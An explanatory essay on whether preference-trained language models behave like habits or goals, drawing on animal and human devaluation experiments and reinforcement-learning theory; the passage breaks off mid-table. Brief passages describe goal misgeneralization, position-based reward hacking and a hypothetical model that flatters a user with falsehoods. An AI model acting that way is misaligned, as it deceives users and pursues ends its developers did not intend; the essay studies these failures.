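# Do policies trained without explicit reward representations generalize like habits or like goals?

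## What is being asked, and what do habit, goal and reward mean here?

To train language models on human preferences, developers have people compare two answers to the same question, then make answers like the preferred one more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that does this without first building a separate model of what people like. Psychologists have long distinguished two reasons why an animal repeats an action that once brought a reward. The action may be a habit, which the situation triggers, or it may serve a goal, because the animal expects it to bring something it currently values. The question is whether the behavior of a model trained by DPO is more like a habit or a goal-directed action once circumstances change.

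*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and used DPO to train it on ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the people came back and talked to several models without knowing which was which. Opening answers from the preference-trained models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, and an automatic grader also found them more flattering. Participants tended to choose longer opening answers, with each extra 100 characters associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen.

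Now suppose these people start listening to the answers over a car speaker, and the extra sentences become a nuisance. (This scenario is invented; in the real study, 92% of the returning participants agreed that their old statement of preferences still held.) Nobody retrains the model, but its prompt now includes the information that this person is driving and that long answers have become useless to them. If the length is a habit, the model keeps giving long answers, because it still receives the same kinds of question and the link between those questions and long answers hasn't changed. If the length was a means of satisfying the listener, the model shortens its answers from the first question, without needing complaints to learn from.

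The new information given to the model has to be about what long answers are now worth. An order to use twenty words or fewer instead names a different action, and a model can fail to follow it for reasons other than a trained preference for length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, exceeded stated word limits almost half the time. Preference training cannot fully explain such failures, even though they look like a trained preference for length overriding the user. Llama 3 8B exceeded 72% of the limits on one benchmark before any instruction or preference training, and only 7% after it.

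### Habit and goal

The definitions come from work on animals. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), Turner and Balleine say that a habit rests on a learned link between a stimulus and a response, while a goal-directed action rests on a link between the response and its outcome. The standard way to tell them apart is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the action stops. But Turner and Balleine warn that an action that continues is only weak evidence of habit, since a confused animal will also continue. The same warning applies to language models, so the overrun word limits could reflect confusion rather than habit. *Bad habits–good goals?*, a review of habit research on alcoholism, places each response on a continuum between the two kinds of control, so the model in the car might shorten its answers by a third, which would fit neither pure habit nor purely goal-directed action.

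A language model's habit is a general tendency rather than a stored sentence. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), models trained by DPO wrote answers that were longer on average than both the preferred and the rejected answers in their training data. They had learned to favor length, not just to match typical examples. A tendency like this might persist after the listener's wishes change.

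AI researchers use "goal" more loosely than psychologists do. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin is always in the same place. When the coin is moved, the agent still avoids obstacles skilfully and runs to the old spot. Researchers call this pursuing a goal because the agent still acts skilfully and heads for a particular place. A psychologist would ask whether the agent would stop running there if arriving became worthless, and moving the coin doesn't test that. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case where the distinction is harder to draw. A language model trained on questions whose correct option was labelled A came to choose by position. The paper calls this a wrongly learned goal, but it could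 equally be described as a habit of picking A whenever the options appear.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides much richer data with the same ambiguity. Brown and Young trained 108 small agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects in mazes it had never seen. Using one score per object, they could predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. The agents' choices were therefore largely consistent, although nothing in training required it. The agents also kept seeking features from their first stage of training after a second stage had rewarded a different object. Brown and Young describe this as values that persist, but habits also persist after the reward for them ends. The experiment cannot distinguish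 between the two because the second stage in these runs contained only the new object, so the agents never had a chance to learn that the old features were no longer rewarded.

The stricter, psychological meaning is the useful one for preference-trained models, because a policy can be competent in a new situation without being sensitive to what an outcome is currently worth.

### From preferences to a policy

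A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Together, the token probabilities determine the probability of every possible response. A reward is a number that scores how good a response is. Hardly anyone can give a chat answer such a score, so developers collect preference pairs instead, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the one someone preferred. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

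Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the pairs into a policy in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people prefer, under an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

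Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. People pick A half the time when the scores are equal, and about 88% of the time when r(A) is higby 2. In the second stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy toward higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training.

Direct preference methods, most notably DPO, train the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. They raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference policy. This produces a single network that generates text and can also be used to score any response. The score, called the implicit reward, comes from comparing the probability the network assigns to the response with the probability the reference policy assigns to it.

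### Weights and prompt

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns input into output. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so a model's replies differ only because of the prompt and a random draw among the likely next words. The prompt is all the text the model reads before answering, including instructions, the conversation so far, and notes saved from earlier sessions. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) gives a simple way to tell whether a behaviour comes from the prompt or the weights, which is to open a new conversation with nothing carried over. If the behaviour disappears, it came from the prompt, and if it remains, it comes from the weights.

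Giving a model information about people's preferences in its prompt does not have the same effect as training it on those preferences. Kirk and colleagues tried both. For the prompted versions, they took a model with no extra training and described each participant in its prompt, either by demographics alone or with a summary of that person's earlier ratings and conversations. Participants picked these models' opening answers 18% of the time, compared with 22% for the generic model and 28.5% for the model trained by DPO on everyone's pooled ratings. The prompted models were picked less often in large part because their answers were shorter.

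In the car example, the tendency to give long answers is stored in the model's weights, while the news about the driver is only in the prompt. The long answers would return in a new conversation that didn't include the news. In a rat, this would look like a relapse, but here it would happen only because the model lacks the information.

Even when a model adjusts to its prompt, that does not show it is acting from a goal. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also describes a remedy, which is to run DPO on pairs where the prompt states a word limit and an answer that exceeds it is marked as worse. Models trained this way broke fewer limits, but they may only have learned to respond to another cue, the phrase "[N] words or less". A better test for a goal is to tell the model something that changes the value of a long answer, in words that training never paired with short answers.

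### Three things that "explicit reward representation" can mean

The first meaning is a reward model used in training. DPO has none by design, but this matters less than it sounds, because a policy trained by RLHF also ordinarily answers users without its reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) also proves that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy under ideal conditions: the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, the best policy is attainable, and both optimizations run to completion. Real training falls short of these conditions, and RLHF with fresh samples usually beats training on a fixed set of pairs. According to the paper, the best-supported explanation is that judging an answer is often easier to learn than writing one. Even so, the theorem means that we can't infer "habit" simply from "no reward model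 in training", because the same conclusion would then have to apply to some RLHF policies.

A second meaning is a value encoded inside the trained network, in a pattern of activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that tracks how good a response is or how well things are going. DPO neither requires nor rules out such a pattern, so whether one exists is an empirical question. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), simple classifiers used the activations of DPO-trained models to predict, with at least 99.8% accuracy, whether a text would have earned positive or negative feedback. Accuracy that high is suspicious, because the classifiers may be detecting features of the text that correlate with the feedback.

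In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) first located a value direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Activation along this direction rises when the model's current approach to a task is working. They then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word from lists. Before training, that word scored highest on the value direction in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, it scored highest in 36.2%, although the DPO objective includes no term for value. The shift is real but modest, since another word still scored higher in most trials.

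In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer are enough to predict whether a model will solve a problem. The reward in their study is a correct answer rather than a person's approval, and they tested for damage in a model trained by reinforcement learning. Their finding therefore makes it more plausible that DPO-trained models encode values, but does not show that they do.

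The third and most demanding meaning is a reward consulted at the moment of choice. A program that simulates several moves, scores where each one leads and takes the best does this explicitly. A DPO-trained model in ordinary use has no such component; it takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token. It can't use the implicit reward for this, because computing that reward requires the reference policy, which is not running alongside. Researchers can add a scorer from outside, as Xu and colleagues did when they used some of the units they had found to guide a search among lines of reasoning. The network might still do something equivalent internally, since the construction of DPO doesn't settle this, but an encoded value is not enough to show that it does. When Jiang and colleagues artificially raised the value of an option in the list, the model did not choose it more often.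 The value seems to reflect confidence in a course already taken.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports a result that points the other way. Models wrote about two meaningless "zones", and while a model processed the text about one of them, Berg and Kaiser injected an activation pattern derived from descriptions of pleasant or unpleasant states. The models' choice between the zones still followed the hidden pattern after the injection was switched off, robustly in five of seven models, although the visible text was identical in every condition. In the one model family where training stages could be compared, the effect was nearly absent at the start, small after training on example answers, and emerged mainly during DPO. So training without a reward model can apparently strengthen the tie between an internal state and a choice. It is less clear whether that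 amounts to a goal, because a tag of "good" or "bad" attached to a zone's name would produce the same choices without any expectation about what choosing the zone will bring.

### What is at stake

If preference-trained policies work like habits, they may fail people whose wishes change, since the weights stay the same until someone retrains them. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) gave 25 leading models six months of conversation with a simulated user whose preferences shifted after events such as a new job. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. Because the outdated preference was in the prompt, this shows a failure to update, not a habit in the weights. If the policies work like goal-directed agents, they can adapt to changed wishes, but they will also act on a mistaken goal if they have learned one.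 Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe how a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct specification, perform well in training because the wrong goal and the intended one coincide there, and then competently pursue the wrong one in new situations. A model that had learned to win approval when its developers meant it to inform would shorten its answers for the driver without being told to, but it would learn just as quickly which falsehoods the driver likes to hear. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a policy that plans toward the wrong end does more harm as it gets better at predicting the results of its actions.

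## How does outcome devaluation tell a habit from a goal?

A habit and a goal-directed action look the same as long as the outcome keeps its value. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food keeps pressing in either case. We can tell the two apart only after the food has become worthless and before the rat has pressed the lever again. Outcome devaluation is a procedure that creates this situation.

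### The rat experiment

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the first experiments of this kind. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received a second food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made the rats avoid one of the foods by injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes sickness, after they ate it. One group learned to avoid the food it had pressed for, and a control group learned to avoid the free food.

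This stage takes place away from the lever because sickness soon after pressing could act as a punishment and weaken the pressing directly, even in a rat that didn't know pressing produced food. When the rat learns to dislike the food away from the lever, that dislike can affect pressing only through the rat's knowledge that pressing produces that food. The control group also got sick and came to dislike a food, so neither sickness nor a general loss of appetite can explain a difference between the groups.

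The rats then returned to the lever, which no longer produced anything. If pressing still delivered food during this test, every press by a rat in the experimental group would bring something disgusting, and even a habit would fade. Any rat presses less once it gets nothing for it, so the test compares the groups. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than the controls. Pressing had never brought them food they already disliked, so they must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food.

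When the lever later produced food again, the rats' behavior confirmed that the two groups disliked their respective foods about equally. This check matters most when rats keep pressing after devaluation, because a rat that still likes the food has good reason to press for it.

Getting sick once after having a food may not be enough to change what a rat does to get it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Eight rats received an injection that made them sick straight after their only session with sugar water. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the sickness with the sugar. In a test without feedback the next day, the rats injected straight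 away performed the final action less often than the others, but performed the first action just as often.

In a second experiment, some rats tasted the sugar water again between the sickness and the test, and these rats cut back on the opening action too. They apparently had to taste the sugar water to learn that it had become unpleasant. An experimenter who relied on the first experiment alone would have mistaken the rats' missing knowledge for a habit.

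### Overtraining

Adams's next study, published in 1982, varied the amount of practice. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) reports that some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500 before the experimenters devalued the food. In a test where pressing delivered no food, the 100-press group pressed less than controls whose food was still good, while the 500-press group pressed as much as their controls. The rats in the 500-press group did dislike the food, since their pressing fell once the lever delivered it again. This is the classic evidence that overtraining, meaning practice well beyond what it takes to learn an action, turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

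The change depends on more than repetition. Adams also had rats make about 500 presses for only 100 pellets. Rats that did this over two days still pressed less after devaluation, while rats that did it over ten days did not. In another experiment, rats became insensitive to devaluation after receiving hundreds of extra free pellets with the lever withdrawn, although they had earned no more pellets by pressing than a group that stayed sensitive. The spacing of training and experience of the reward both mattered, so "more training" can mean several things with different effects.

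In later experiments, rats stayed goal-directed through far more practice. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews work in which rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when the food lost its value. When rats are free to press throughout a session, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit. Predictability seems to explain the difference, since only about half of the tones had brought any food. When the experimenters made every tone bring food, with the same total number of rewarded presses, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its reward becomes predictable.

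Habits also tend to form sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing brings more food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time, so faster pressing brings little extra. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

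Having a choice during training also protects against habit. Klossek and colleagues showed this in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of two butterflies on a screen to play cartoon clips. Each butterfly played clips from a different series. Half of the children always saw both butterflies and could choose, while the rest saw one at a time. The experimenters then made one series boring by playing its three clips five times in a row, and let the children touch either butterfly for a minute without any clips playing. Children who had trained with a choice preferred the butterfly for the other series. Children who had trained without a choice showed no such preference, although they had seen only about ten clips from each series, too few to count as overtraining. The devaluation test alone cannot show whether these children had quickly formed a habit or had never properly learned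 which butterfly played which series.

### When the action stops causing the outcome

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. Its companion test, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome as attractive as before and changes whether the action brings it about. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, measure the link between action and outcome with a difference between two probabilities:

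ΔP = P(outcome if you act) − P(outcome if you don't)

In the training stage, a key press earned coins with probability 0.6 and doing nothing earned none, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test stage, a key press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but doing nothing earned them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Someone who wanted coins should therefore have stopped pressing the key.

Rats can pass or fail a version of this test depending on how much training they have had. In a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, rats pressed two levers for pellets. The experimenters then delivered sugar water without requiring a press, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever pressed that lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both.

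A devaluation test can be run without feedback, but a contingency degradation test can't, unless someone tells the subject about the change. Otherwise the subject has to experience the new arrangement, so a response that persists may only show slow learning. The two tests also depend on partly different brain circuits. Molinero and colleagues cite rat studies in which damage to hippocampal structures removed sensitivity to contingency degradation but left sensitivity to devaluation intact. The two tests are therefore not interchangeable.

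Molinero and colleagues found no effect of overtraining in three experiments with people. In one, 50 students practised over three days, with 24 two-minute blocks for one shape on the screen and 6 for another. By the end of training, they responded in about 90% of one-second windows for both shapes. Once it was better not to respond, this fell to 38% for the overtrained shape and 36% for the other. Participants varied a lot around these averages, because after the change their judgments of whether pressing the key helped or hurt differed widely. Some of those who kept pressing may not have noticed the change.

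### Telling people that an outcome is worthless

With people, experimenters can replace lithium chloride with instructed devaluation, which means telling participants that an outcome has lost its value. Telling a language model that long answers have become useless to a driver is the same kind of manipulation. The best-known version is the slips-of-action task. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) used a simple form of this task. Participants saw abstract logos and learned by trial and error whether to press a left or a right key for each. Each logo led to its own kind of coin. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash and showed the four coins with two crossed out. After that, each logo appeared for one second, without feedback, and participants lost points for slips of action, which were key presses for crossed-out coins.

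For years, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people press keys for two snacks, then fed them one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while people who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. De Wit and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016, twice by copying Tricomi's procedure.

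| Task in de Wit and colleagues | People | Amount of training compared | Did more training make people less sensitive to devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal press to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No (p = .19) |
| Pedal press to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No clear effect (p = .062) |
| Slips of action | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per logo | No (p = .21) |
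| Key press for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average | No |
| Key press for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average | No |

Devaluation worked well. In the shock experiment, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told participants so. Participants cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74% on average, and to the other signal by 2%. The noise experiment came closest to showing an overtraining effect, because the group with 48 trials differed from the group with 4. But the group with 96 trials, where an effect of repetition should have been strongest, did not differ from the group with 4.

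These null results vary in strength. In the slips-of-action task and both snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if extra training made no difference as if it did. In the shock experiment the ratio was less than two to one, which is very weak evidence. Participants in all five experiments still made some responses for the devalued outcome, especially in the two with snacks, but de Wit and colleagues could not increase this responding by adding practice. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) reports a similar failure after a fivefold increase in training, although all of that training took place in a single session.

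The habits may have formed without showing, because healthy adults may be able to override a learned response when they know it has become pointless. De Wit and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding more than healthy people did to avoid a shock that had been disconnected, but only after extended training. Both groups may have formed the habit, but only the healthy people could suppress it. In the slips-of-action task, patients who knew less about which response led to which outcome made more errors, but their errors were unrelated to how well they knew which response went with which picture. This suggests weak goal-directed control more than strong habit.

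Bouton proposes that something in the snack experiments' procedures turned habits back into goal-directed actions. Overtrained rats have shown this reversal, becoming sensitive to devaluation again after an unexpected meal of a different pellet just before the test. The snack experiments did something similar by giving participants an unexpected extra helping of food shortly before testing, but so did Tricomi's original experiment, where the habit persisted.

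### Devaluation that doesn't devalue

Two later teams repeated the snack experiment, and their results led to a dispute about what it means when people keep pressing after eating their fill. Pool and colleagues ran it at several sites, and Gera and colleagues put participants in an MRI scanner, as Tricomi had. Neither team found an effect of training length, but in both studies most participants barely changed their pressing after eating their fill, even with only one day of practice. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that more training has no further effect.

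In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, which is that many of these participants still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it immediately, and being full wears off. Someone who presses for chips to take home is pursuing a goal, but the experimenter records the press as a habit.

To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that stood for money. After excluding 16 students who failed a test of which on-screen image led to which reward, they had 107, of whom 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Participants then saw a message that one of the rewards would now reduce their earnings. Training length again did not reliably change the effect of devaluation (p = .166), but this time most people adjusted their pressing. A cluster analysis put 71 participants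 in a sensitive group and 36 in a supposedly insensitive one, but even the second group changed its pressing about as much as the sensitive participants in the earlier studies had.

Participants who rated the devalued reward as more pleasant also adjusted less. The rank correlation between the success of the devaluation and the change in behavior was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalyzed the older data and found the same relation, with correlations of 0.20 for Pool's participants and 0.28 for Gera's. These correlations are modest and leave most of the variation unexplained, and the team had not registered the analyses in advance. Some of the people who kept pressing could still have been acting from habit. The experiment also changed both the reward and the method of devaluation, so it doesn't show which change made more people adjust. Still, a drop in a group's average liking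 for the reward is not enough to call an individual's persistence a habit.

The scoring caused trouble of its own. All three teams sorted participants by an index of this form:

index = (change in pressing for the valued reward) − (change in pressing for the devalued reward)

In an invented example, one person presses three times a second for each of two rewards before devaluation. Afterwards, they still press three times a second for the valued reward but only once a second for the devalued one. The changes are 0 and −2, so the index is 2. A second person presses 0.2 times a second for each reward before devaluation, then keeps that rate for the valued reward and stops pressing for the devalued one. Their index is 0.2, close to the zero that supposedly marks a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found real cases like this, in which people labelled insensitive had never pressed for the devalued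 reward during the test.

### Time pressure

Experimenters have had more success detecting habits in people when they leave them less time to think. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, described by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, participants learned which of four responses went with which of four pictures, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the pictures. People with four days of practice gave the old response more often, but only when they had to answer very soon after the picture appeared. When they had longer to prepare, the effect of training disappeared. This isn't a devaluation test, because it changes the correct response rather than the value of the outcome, but it shows that a habit can go undetected in a test that allows time for reflection.

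*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) also reports that overtraining increased habitual slips, both in a maze task with several steps per trial (p = .011) and in a one-step version (p = .020). *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports success with a different method. It attributes many earlier failures to unfamiliar laboratory settings and training that was too short and bunched together, whereas everyday habits take weeks or months to form. That fits Adams's finding that the same number of presses became a habit in rats when spread over ten days, but not over two.

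### What each result justifies

When devaluing an outcome reduces an action in a test without feedback, relative to a proper control, the subject has very probably learned that the action leads to that outcome and is using the outcome's current value. The rival explanation is a general loss of the excitement that cues near a reward produce. Balleine and colleagues explain the drop in the final action of their chain, the one closest to the sugar water, in this way. A choice between two actions with different outcomes helps distinguish the explanations, because lower excitement would reduce both actions, while a subject that knows what each action brings will give up only the one whose outcome was devalued.

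A drop in responding after devaluation is also limited evidence about behavior in other situations. Hardwick's participants looked flexible when they had time to respond but habitual when they didn't. Bouton describes rats that had a little lever training in one chamber and much more in another. After devaluation, their lever pressing was habitual in the chamber with more training and goal-directed in the other.

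Persistence is harder to interpret, because confused subjects persist too. To call it a habit, the experimenter needs evidence that the subject no longer wants the outcome, knows which action produces it, and has no other reason to act, such as boredom or a wish to do well in the experiment. It also helps to check whether persistence grows with practice, because confusion about the task should shrink. Among Vázquez-Millán's participants, 40 of the 52 with longer training fell in the sensitive cluster, compared with 31 of the 55 with shorter training, as one would expect if those who persisted were mostly confused. Adams's rats persisted more after extended training, but they cut back as soon as the lever delivered the food they disliked, so habit is the best explanation of their behavior. Even then, as de Wit and colleagues point out, the test measures only the balance between habitual and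 goal-directed control. An action can persist because the habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak. Separating these possibilities requires measuring each kind of control, which computational accounts of learning try to do.

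## What does the model-based and model-free account add, and how far does it hold?

A devaluation test doesn't show what the subject has stored or how it chooses. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, offered an explanation based on reinforcement learning, the theory of how to learn which actions bring the most reward. They proposed that the brain values actions in two ways. Model-free learning stores a value for each action, and these cached values produce habits. Model-based learning stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when a choice comes up, which produces goal-directed actions. They also proposed that when the two values differ, the brain uses the one likely to be more accurate.

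### Cached and computed values

The cached value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow if the learner takes action a in situation s. After each step, the learner corrects it:

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × δ

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and a′ is the action taken there. The prediction error δ is the difference between what the learner found and what it had expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) fitted a slightly extended form of this rule to people's choices. Neuroscientists also use the prediction error to explain why dopamine neurons respond at first to a reward and later to the cues that predict it.

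For example, a rat might press a lever, which drops a pellet into a tray, and then go to the tray to eat. In this example, eating is worth 1, α is 0.5, and pressing and going to the tray both start with a value of 0. On the first trial, the value of pressing stays at 0 because the next step, going to the tray, is still worth 0. The rat then eats, and the value of going to the tray rises to 0.5. On the second trial, pressing leads to a step worth 0.5, so the value of pressing rises to 0.25, and the value of going to the tray rises to 0.75. Value travels backward one step at a time, and after enough trials both values are close to 1.

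The cached value of pressing doesn't record which food the lever brings, or that it brings food at all. If the pellets later make the rat sick in another cage, the value stays close to 1 until the rat presses again and gets the bad pellets. A learner that relies on cached values therefore keeps pressing in a test without feedback.

A model-based learner stores two other things: the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and the reward R that each final situation brings. It computes the value of an action by looking ahead:

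Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all the situations that might follow, and "max" means that the learner assumes it will take the best action in each of them. At the end of the chain, the value is R. If pressing always delivers a pellet and going to the tray always leads to eating it, the value of pressing is 1 × 1 × R(pellet). As soon as the learner sets R(pellet) to 0, the value of pressing is 0, even though the rat hasn't touched the lever since. This method can take a lot of computation, because three possible actions at each of five steps already give 243 sequences to consider.

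### Which value controls the action?

In Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, each system estimates an action's value, along with a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. For each action, the estimate with the smaller variance is used. The model-free system's cached values make poor use of experience, because information about a reward takes several trials to reach the early actions in a chain. The model-based system's computed values use each experience immediately, but the brain can't search every branch, so the account adds some error for each step of looking ahead. The account also assumes that the world may change, so both systems give old experience less weight and neither variance falls to zero.

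Daw, Niv and Dayan simulated rats in this way. Early in training, the computed value was always the more certain one, so the simulated rats were sensitive to devaluation. With more training, the cached value took over for the lever press, which needs two steps of looking ahead, but not for going to the tray, which needs only one. When the simulated rats could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, they had less experience of each action, and the computed values kept control throughout. Real rats show the same pattern, including staying sensitive to devaluation after overtraining when they choose between two actions for two foods. The evidence about going to the tray is weaker, since in the main experiment the effect was significant only after the experimenters pooled several groups of rats.

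The simulations reproduce which behaviors become insensitive but not how fast rats press, and Daw, Niv and Dayan did not try to fit exact rates. The switch to habit depends on the assumption that looking ahead introduces error. Without that error, the model-based estimates would remain more reliable indefinitely, because they make better use of the same experience.

Studies of brain damage support the idea of two separate systems more directly. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the brain's dopamine. When experimenters damage its dorsolateral part in rats, or cut off the dopamine supply there, overtrained rats remain sensitive to devaluation. After damage to the dorsomedial part, or to a region of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing for a devalued food. Each system can apparently control behavior when the other is disabled.

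The account also offers a new explanation for why the rats had to taste the sugar water again before they cut back on the first action of a chain. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that the taste made the model-based estimate more certain, without teaching the rats anything new about the sugar water, and that the action then came under the control of this estimate instead of the cached value. They therefore predict that rats with damage to the habit system wouldn't need the extra taste.

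Other data fit Daw, Niv and Dayan's account less well. The rats in Bouton's review stayed goal-directed despite long training when only about half of the tones brought food. On that account, a reward that comes half the time is no longer uncertain once the learner knows its probability. Irregular rewards make that probability harder to learn for both systems, so it isn't clear why the model-based one should benefit.

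A rival rule drops the idea that habits win by being more accurate. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, assume that looking ahead always gives the better answer but takes time. The brain looks ahead only when

expected gain from knowing the exact value > thinking time × average reward per unit of time

In an invented example, an animal usually earns two pellets a second and takes half a second to think, so it forgoes one pellet by thinking. Early in training, the cached values of two actions are so uncertain that either might be better. The expected gain from finding out which is better could be two pellets, so the animal thinks. After long training, one action is clearly better and the expected gain is only a tenth of a pellet, so the animal acts on the cached value. If both actions are equally good, finding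 out stays worthwhile, which would explain why a choice between two equally valued options remains sensitive to devaluation. Keramati and colleagues also point to rats in mazes, which pause at a junction and look each way before choosing, and do so less after extensive training.

This rule fits the finding that people show habits mainly when they have to answer quickly, though Daw, Niv and Dayan could also explain the finding by assuming that a hurried search is less accurate. Under the rule, the brain estimates the gain from thinking using only cached values, which spoken instructions don't change. So in instructed devaluation, someone told that an outcome is now worthless could know everything needed to stop responding and still not pause to work it out.

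### Swapping the rewards or the routes

Many learners fall between a cached value and a full model. The best-known intermediate is the successor representation, which stores a prediction of where each starting point eventually leads and combines it with current rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) gives the formula:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

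M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the learner expects when it starts from s, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the current reward at s′. The learner can acquire M through the same kind of error correction that produces cached values, using visits in place of rewards. It doesn't have to simulate the route step by step when it chooses.

An invented example shows how the three learners differ. A building has two entrances. The red door leads through the kitchen to an oak chest holding 10 coins. The blue door leads through the library to an iron chest holding 1 coin. To keep the arithmetic simple, later visits are not discounted. After enough practice, all three learners value the red door at 10 and the blue door at 1, and choose red.

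Next, the learner relearns part of the building, always starting in the kitchen or the library and never at the doors. In one version, someone has swapped the coins. The kitchen still leads to the oak chest, but that chest now holds 1 coin and the iron chest holds 10. In the other version, someone has swapped the passages. The oak chest still holds 10 coins, but the kitchen now leads to the iron chest and the library to the oak chest. In both versions, the red door now leads to 1 coin and the blue door to 10, so the learner should switch to the blue door.

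The model-free learner has a cached value of 10 for the red door and 1 for the blue. It hasn't used either door since the change, so it chooses red in both versions.

The successor learner has stored predictions that the red door leads to the kitchen and the oak chest, and that the blue door leads to the library and the iron chest. When the coins change, it looks up the new rewards, gets 1 for red and 10 for blue, and switches to blue. When the passages change, it learns that the kitchen leads to the iron chest, but this doesn't update its separate prediction for the red door. It still predicts that the red door leads to the oak chest, which still holds 10 coins, so it chooses red.

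The model-based learner recalculates each door's value by following the route step by step. For the red door, it goes from the kitchen to whichever chest the kitchen now leads to, then counts the coins now in that chest. In both versions it calculates 1 for red and 10 for blue, so it switches to blue.

| Learner | What it has stored about the red door | Choice after the coins are swapped | Choice after the passages are swapped |
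|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A value of 10 | Red (wrong) | Red (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Visits to the kitchen and the oak chest | Blue (right) | Red (wrong) |
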